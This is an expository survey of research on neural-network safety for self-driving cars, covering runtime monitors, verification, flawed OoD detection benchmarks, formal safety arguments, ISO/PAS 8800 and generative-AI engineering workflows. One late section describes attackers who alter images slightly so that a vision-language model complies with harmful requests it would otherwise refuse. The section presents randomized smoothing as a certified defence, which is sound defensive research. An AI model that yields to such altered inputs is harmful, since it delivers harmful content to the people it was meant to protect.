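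Henzinger and colleagues also explain more clearly what the result means. Their proof that a rejected input does not belong to the predicted class holds only for a box that has "converged", meaning that no further input of that class could enlarge it. Engineers cannot confirm convergence for camera images. For unfamiliar inputs that fall inside a box, Henzinger's group suggests running another detection method in parallel.

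Cheng's team arrived at boxes independently at around the same time, because they needed one for a proof. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) examined an Audi network that reads a camera image and outputs the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face. They wanted to prove that the network never directs the car far to the left when the road bends to the right. The two usual obstacles were that no known formula over pixels expresses a bend in the road and that the network was too large for a solver.

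They expressed the condition by training a small additional network to detect from the values of a late layer whether the road bends to the right. They reduced the size of the problem by leaving out everything before that layer. The solver then uses the mixed-integer encoding to search for values of the late layer at which the additional network detects a right-hand bend and the main network steers far left.

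If the solver may choose any neuron values, it finds combinations that no real road would produce. The team therefore restricted it to the range of values each neuron took in training, such as −0.1 to 0.6 for one neuron. The proof then holds only for images whose neuron values fall within these ranges, and a runtime monitor checks this for every image. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove that a component behaves correctly under a stated assumption and check that assumption separately. When this monitor raises no warning, the proof's assumption about the neuron values holds for the current image.

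The team proved the rule about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on when the road bends to the right, and suspected that the network itself was the cause. Simple boxes were often too loose for a proof, so they sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. For some conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the additional network did little better than chance. Their explanation is that a network trained to output a driving direction discards unrelated information before its last layers.

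The proof also depends on the additional network being right, which the monitor does not check. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a statistical version. If the additional network misses a right-hand bend in 2% of all images, they can claim that the rule holds with a probability of only 98%, and only if the images used to train it are safe. Even 98% can sound better than it is, because if 10% of the images show right-hand bends, the network misses a fifth of the cases the rule covers.

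### Flawed tests for object detectors

The networks discussed so far give one answer per image. An object detector instead draws a rectangle around each object it finds and names its class, but it can report objects that are not there. *BAM* (2024), by Changshun Wu, Weicheng He, Cheng and two others, applies clustered boxes to the features of each detected object. Competing methods required changes to the detector's architecture and training. Later papers develop the idea. *LoRA-BAM* (2025), which Wu and Cheng co-wrote, uses boxes to filter out questions a specialised language model is not competent to answer, and *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score.

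The five researchers who developed BAM also found flaws in the standard tests for such filters, including in the data they had used to evaluate BAM. These tests measure how well a filter rejects out-of-distribution (OoD) inputs, which are unlike the training data. The usual measure, FPR95, is the share of detections in OoD images that the filter keeps when its threshold is set to keep 95% of the detections in ordinary images. A lower value is better.

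The OoD images should contain no objects from classes the detector knows. But He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, found such objects in 104 of the 1,852 images in a widely used test set. When a detector correctly found a car in one of these images, the test counted it as a false detection, so better detectors got worse scores. Such detections made up about 13% of all detections in the set. They raised FPR95 by 9.85 percentage points for a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC (everyday photos) and by 5.58 points for one trained on BDD-100K (driving scenes).

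The ordinary images had the opposite problem, because some contained unlabelled objects of unknown classes, such as camels and penguins. If the detector mistakes a camel for a known object and the filter rejects it, the rejection counts as a mistake. Engineers then have to loosen the threshold to keep 95% of the detections. Cheng and his colleagues estimate that BDD-100K contains 8,129 unknown objects among about 194,000. The filter is allowed to reject 5%, or about 9,700. If the detector reacted to all the unknown objects and the filter rejected them all, they would make up more than four fifths of the allowed rejections.

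These counts are estimates, since the team obtained them with another neural network that recognises over 500 categories. They are still strong evidence that earlier results understated how well the filters worked.

Unusual-looking members of known classes, such as oddly shaped birds, also loosen the threshold. Without them, BAM's FPR95 on the PASCAL-VOC task falls from 53% to 45%. Cheng and his colleagues recommend reporting both figures. The figure that includes the unusual cases is more relevant for a car, which must still recognize a pedestrian in a strange costume.

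### Retraining the detector

The filters were still not good enough after the tests were corrected, so the team also changed the detector, which normally learns only from known objects and the backgrounds around them. They collected about 2,000 images of things that resemble the known classes but do not belong to them, and continued training the detector with these images labelled as background. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from YOLO, a family of fast detectors, to two other designs.

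They built two new test sets of 1,000 images each, one with objects similar to the known classes and one with very different objects or none. The table shows the total false detections across both sets for detectors trained on BDD-100K. The filter is KNN, which compares an object's features with those of the most similar training examples. The team chose it over their own BAM because it performed slightly better overall.

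| Detector | Original | With filter | Retrained | Retrained, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 1,367 | 734 | 218 | 127 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4,210 | 2,115 | 636 | 374 |
| RT-DETR | 4,365 | 2,660 | 1,393 | 765 |

Retraining alone removed 84% of YOLOv10's false detections, the filter alone removed 46%, and the two together removed 91%. The 91% figure depends on a favourable threshold, because it matches the filter's performance when unusual known objects are left out. With those objects included, the filter's published pass rates imply that 150 false detections would remain instead of 127, so the combined reduction would be 89%.

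Ordinary accuracy fell by about one percentage point on the standard score for detectors. Accuracy on small and half-hidden objects barely changed, but it was very low to begin with, according to the paper. With a threshold that keeps 95% of ordinary detections, the filter also relabels the other 5% as unknown, and most of those are real cars or pedestrians.

Engineers can also use retraining to reduce a specific fault they discover after release. A detector trained on driving scenes reported more than 1,000 pedestrians in a set of horse pictures, but only about 300 after further training with 100 horse images. This helps with what Cheng and his colleagues want to prevent, which is emergency braking for pedestrians who do not exist. But a horse on the road is still an obstacle. The original detector's mistake might at least have made the car brake, whereas the retrained detector is supposed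 to treat the horse as background. A car that uses their method therefore needs another way to notice obstacles of unknown classes, such as a lidar sensor, which measures distances with laser light.

Some false detections survived both measures. The detector mistook a clothed bear sculpture for a person and a monkey on grass for a bird, probably because birds in the training images often appeared against greenery. Here the features themselves are misleading, so a monitor that examines them has little evidence of the error. In the 2026 paper *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions*, Yan, Li, Cheng and colleagues instead compared a detector's outputs with the labels in the training data and with each other over time. These checks can expose a pedestrian of impossible size or one who vanishes between two frames. They would probably miss a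 clothed bear sculpture on a pavement, because it is about the right size and does not vanish.

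## From single methods to a safety argument, and on to generative AI

Coverage figures, proofs and monitors each support part of the claim that a car is safe, but an assessor also has to know whether together they establish the whole claim. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) translated a small safety argument into formulas and used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to see whether the conclusion followed, which at first it did not.

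### Proving that an argument is complete

Their example is an object detector for pedestrians. Developers usually score each rectangle it predicts by "intersection over union", the area it shares with the rectangle labelled as correct divided by the total area the two cover. A rectangle with a higher score can be less safe. If the predicted rectangle covers the left 80% of a pedestrian, it scores 0.8, but a car that treats everything outside the rectangle as free road could hit the other 20%. A rectangle that contains the whole pedestrian but is three times the size of the labelled one scores 0.33, yet the car would stay clear. Cheng, Schuster and Burton therefore call a detection safe only if the predicted rectangle contains the whole labelled one.

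Detectors often fail this test, so the team added a step after the network that enlarges every rectangle. Engineers use the training images to measure how much wider and taller each rectangle must be to cover its label. In the paper's example, three rectangles need to be 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0 times as wide, and 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0 times as tall. The added step applies the largest factors, making every future rectangle 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as tall. This more than doubles the area the car has to avoid, a drawback the team did not measure.

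The team's first safety argument, a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, had the goal that enlarged rectangles always cover the pedestrian in operation. It rested on two claims:

- E1: the training data faithfully represent the conditions in which the car will drive.
- E2: on the training images, the enlarged rectangles always cover the labels.

This looks complete, but E2 is about labels and the goal is about pedestrians. The formal translation exposed the gap, and the team had to add two more claims:

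- E3: every label in the training data contains the whole pedestrian.
- E4: if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

The proof then works. On the training images, the enlarged rectangle covers the label (E2) and the label covers the pedestrian (E3), so the rectangle covers the pedestrian (E4). E1 extends this result to all driving conditions.

E4 is obvious to a person, but E3 is a useful discovery, because an annotator may have left someone's arm out of a label, and somebody now has to check. Some researchers use Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of combining degrees of belief, to calculate confidence in a goal from confidence in its evidence. Full confidence in E1 and E2 could then produce full confidence in the goal, even though the goal does not follow without E3. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such a figure is at most an upper bound.

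The proof depends on E1, which the team calls extremely strong. In its formal version, any property shared by all training images also holds for every image the car will ever see. Taken literally, this could be true only if the car never met a new image, because "belongs to the training set" is also such a property. The team chose E1 to keep the example simple and left a measurable replacement to later work. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), published about two months later, has a less formal standard for when an argument is finished. It recommends refining the argument until "a qualitative consensus of safety can be reached", and asks researchers to show that their methods reduce safety-related failures.

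### A statistical guarantee

A realistic version of E1 would have to allow for some errors. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) that existing methods cannot provide the guarantee that safety-critical systems need. According to their survey, approximate proof methods could handle up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while networks in practical use had millions. Tests that cover more neurons do not reliably find more faults. Engineers can sometimes argue that ordinary software may be free of faults, but they cannot argue this for neural networks because their failures are too easy to find.

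The team therefore aims for a statistical claim:

P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here "error" is the probability that the network gives a wrong answer in real operation, and ε and δ are small numbers. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, engineers would be more than 95% confident that the network is wrong in at most 1% of cases.

They propose to reach this in two steps. Engineers start with the whole system and use simulation to find which of the network's errors matter. They also have to consider whether failures coincide. Rain, for example, can blur the camera image and make the road slippery at the same time, and then the network's average error rate is not enough.

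The other step covers the network together with a runtime monitor. The monitor groups known inputs into boxes by their neuron values, much like the box monitors described earlier. It accepts the network's decision if the input falls into a box where the network has behaved well, and rejects it if the input falls into a box where the network has behaved badly. Engineers then estimate how often the network is wrong inside each box, and how often future inputs will fall into a box that lets the monitor accept or reject the decision.

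One of the suggested tools for the error rate is Hoeffding's inequality. For a box with m data points, it gives a margin of

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

With 1,000 points and δ = 0.05, the true error rate is at most 3.9 percentage points above the observed one. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million points in that box. (If the network made no errors on the 1,000 points, an exact calculation gives a much better limit of 0.3%.)

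The calculation assumes that the points are independent samples from real operation, that engineers did not use them to train the network or draw the boxes, and that driving conditions stay the same. Having many boxes is also a problem, because with 100 boxes and 95% confidence in each limit, up to five limits would be wrong on average. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two estimates to future work, so their proposed method does not yet give a guarantee.

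Cheng had earlier been sceptical of such claims. In the 2018 paper on activation patterns, Cheng and colleagues wrote that test data for self-driving cars would very probably deviate from real data, "making any probabilistic claim hard to be certified". They preferred a guarantee that holds for any data, but the one they offered covered only whether an activation pattern was new. The 2023 paper calls an equally firm guarantee of correct behaviour infeasible in practice.

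The 2018 objection is compatible with the 2023 guarantee if the guarantee holds only when the data come from the conditions in which the car drives. An activation-pattern monitor could help check this, since Cheng's 2018 team suggested that frequent unseen patterns indicate a shift in the data. The monitor would work for a lasting change, such as unfamiliar road signs in a new country, but not for a single rare event, which causes at most a few warnings. The objection still stands for such events, and Cheng and his co-authors confirm in their 2025 paper on statistical foundations that the true distribution of driving scenarios is still missing.

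### From demonstrations to a standard

Cheng looked back on some of this work in an informal talk at the University of Liverpool in December 2022, *Some personal & unsuccessful stories in AI safety research* (Cheng, 2022). In the abstract, he said he would discuss the verification of Audi's networks, the testing of Baidu's Apollo software, the limitations of the solutions he had proposed, and some personal views on how to move AI "from running demos to safe products". He did not specify there which results he considered unsuccessful, and he said nothing about wider risks from AI.

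The biography published with the abstract describes him as a sub-team lead for ISO/PAS 8800 but does not give the sub-team's subject. In the toolbox paper, Cheng and colleagues had already listed transferring their safety concept to standardisation bodies among their ongoing activities.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) is the published result. It applies to safety-related electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. According to the table of contents of ISO's draft, engineers have to derive safety requirements for the AI system, choose suitable technology and architecture, manage the data and document the results. The document also describes properties of AI systems that can support "a convincing safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk". But ISO states that the document does not cover specific methods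 such as deep neural networks in detail. Bensalem and colleagues had complained in 2023 that standards offered only high-level principles and left concrete methods to interpretation. This remains largely true, and a company could follow the document without using any of Cheng's methods.

The document is a publicly available specification, not yet a full international standard. ISO has listed it as due for revision (stage 90.92) since 10 February 2026. A series of full standards is at a preliminary stage. Its first part, as described in ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, would cover definitions and concepts. Work on a companion report with automotive use cases began in June 2026, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN.

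### Generative AI as an engineering tool

Cheng has also applied his approach to generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing from a few labels. With researchers from DENSO, he used language models to help engineers respond to new requirements. Customers' requirement documents can be hundreds of pages long, and every new version may affect the design. The team first prompted a model to find and list all changes in one step. The model skipped instructions and made up content. Larger models reduced these problems but did not eliminate them.

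Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering*, draw four principles from this experience:

- Divide the work into small tasks with defined inputs and outputs.
- Use ordinary algorithms, without a language model, wherever they do the job well.
- Improve the model's answers with techniques from safety engineering, such as combining the answers of different models or returning to the last version that passed a check.
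- Check each answer against conditions that every correct answer must meet.

Because the company's own documents are confidential, the team demonstrated the method on versions 3.1 and 4.0 of Automotive SPICE, a standard for development processes. Each version has about 150 pages. For every section of the new version, a model had to find the relevant sections of the old one. It returned only section numbers, so a simple program could merge the suggestions of several models. Measured against a list of correct answers that engineers had revised, three models together (Qwen3, Nemotron 3 Nano and gpt-oss) found 79% of the relevant sections.

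Merging also keeps every model's wrong suggestions, so the team added a filter based on TF-IDF, a classical method that compares texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. A relevant old section should resemble the new section more than randomly chosen old sections do. The filter removes a suggestion if the random section is the closer match in at least 30% of these comparisons. This raised precision, the share of suggestions that are correct, to 0.87 and slightly lowered recall.

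This is still a weak result for a task in which engineers must not overlook anything critical. The models missed about 21 of every 100 relevant sections, and a filter that only removes suggestions cannot bring them back. The filter may even remove a relevant section that someone has rewritten in new terms. The figures also measure only the search for matching sections, not the final list of changes.

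For each change on that list, the model must quote the old and new passages. If it reports that something is absent from the old version, a program searches that version for similar wording and warns if it finds any. Cheng and colleagues stress that these checks "do not eliminate errors completely" and are meant to alert engineers to likely failures. As with the activation-pattern monitors, passing a check does not prove that an answer is right.

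Checks are stronger where a computer can fully test a condition. When a model updated a design written in the modelling language SysML v2, it sometimes replaced "::" with ".", which made the file unusable. The compiler detects this error every time, and the tool then restores the last valid version. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) also recommend using large models as assistants and checking their outputs with other tools wherever correctness can be defined formally.

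### Monitoring fairness over many answers

Some faults are visible only across many outputs. In *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs*, Cheng, Ruess and colleagues (2024) asked image generators for a "successful business leader", and both genders appeared regularly. When they asked for a "poor person", 13 to 20 pictures could pass before another woman appeared. They call their notion of fairness conditional because the result depends on the subject of the picture.

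Their monitor limits how long a group can be absent. Suppose each of four ethnic groups must appear at least once in every 50 pictures of business leaders. The monitor gives each group a counter that starts at 50. After each picture, it resets the counter of the group shown and lowers the others by 1. If the first 47 pictures all show Asian people, the other three counters stand at 3. All three missing groups must then appear in the next three pictures, so the monitor adds an instruction to each of the next three prompts, naming a different missing group each time. It ignores unrelated prompts and those in which the user has already specified a group.

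Intervening this late keeps interference low but allows a very uneven result. With a limit of 50, one group could appear in 94% of the pictures and the other three in 2% each. The guarantee also depends on a language model judging every prompt correctly, the generator following the added instruction and an image model recognising the group shown.

Even then, the algorithm as printed can fail if the limits differ. For example, with limits of 7, 7, 6 and 50 and a generator that keeps showing the fourth group, the first three counters stand at 2, 2 and 1 after five pictures. The algorithm checks for two counters at 2 before it checks for one at 1, so it requests one of the first two groups, and the third misses its deadline. This problem does not arise when the limits are equal, as in the paper's example.

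### Protecting a model against altered images

A vision-language model answers written questions about an image. An attacker can alter the image slightly so that the model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, a paper that Cheng co-wrote, calculate how large an alteration must be before it can change the outcome:

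1. They make many copies of the image and add random noise to each, leaving the text unchanged.
2. The model answers for each copy, and a second language model labels the answer harmful or harmless.
3. From the number of answers with the more common label, they calculate a lower bound p on that label's true probability.
4. If p is above 0.5, no alteration smaller than R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can change which label is more common.

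σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R measures the change over all pixel values together. The method works because a small alteration barely changes the whole collection of possible noisy copies, even if it would completely change the answer to the original image.

The team used σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence. If all answers for 100 copies are harmless, p is 0.933 and R is 0.75. With 10,000 copies, p rises to 0.9993 and R to 1.60. In experiments with the model LLaVA 1.6, 100 copies likewise gave about half the average radius of 10,000. Using 100 copies took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors, compared with about 38 seconds for 1,000.

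Cheng's 2017 work on maximum resilience covered all allowed inputs of a tiny network. Smoothing works for far larger models, but only for one image and one prompt at a time. It also protects the majority label rather than each answer, so almost half of the noisy copies could still produce harmful answers. It does not cover attacks through the text, which Seferis and colleagues leave to future work.

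The second model's labels may be wrong too. The team proves that p remains a valid lower bound as long as the error rate is below 50%, but the proof assumes that harmful and harmless answers are equally likely to get the wrong label. If the second model instead accepts a quarter of harmful answers as harmless and never makes the opposite mistake, it will label 70% of answers harmless when only 60% are. Even with unlimited samples, the calculated radius would then be 0.26 instead of 0.13.

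### Can deduction work for generative AI?

The 2021 proof needed an exact goal and exact evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that such deductive arguments are not enough for generative AI. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, there is often no agreed correct answer to test against, and a supplier may make updates that the user can't control. Lee, Zhu and colleagues want to add statistical and comparative arguments, for example that a system is no riskier than the one it replaces, and to keep revising the argument as new results arrive.

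Cheng already accepted statistical evidence in 2023, and his 2021 team expected engineers to update parts of an argument after each development cycle. The clearer disagreement is over comparing new systems with old ones. Showing that a new system is no worse helps only if the old one was acceptable, and Lee and colleagues note that many of these older systems never went through formal certification.

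*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) is closer to Cheng's approach. Under its method, the conclusion must follow logically from the premises, and assessors then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a premise or an inference. In its example, good incident monitoring and emergency procedures do not imply that a developer will take a model offline within seven days of discovering a new kind of attack, so the argument needs another premise.

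Statistical evidence can have the same kind of gap. If a developer claims that fewer than 1% of a model's answers are harmful, based on labels from a second model, the claim depends on those labels being right. E3 raises the same problem for pedestrians instead of answers.
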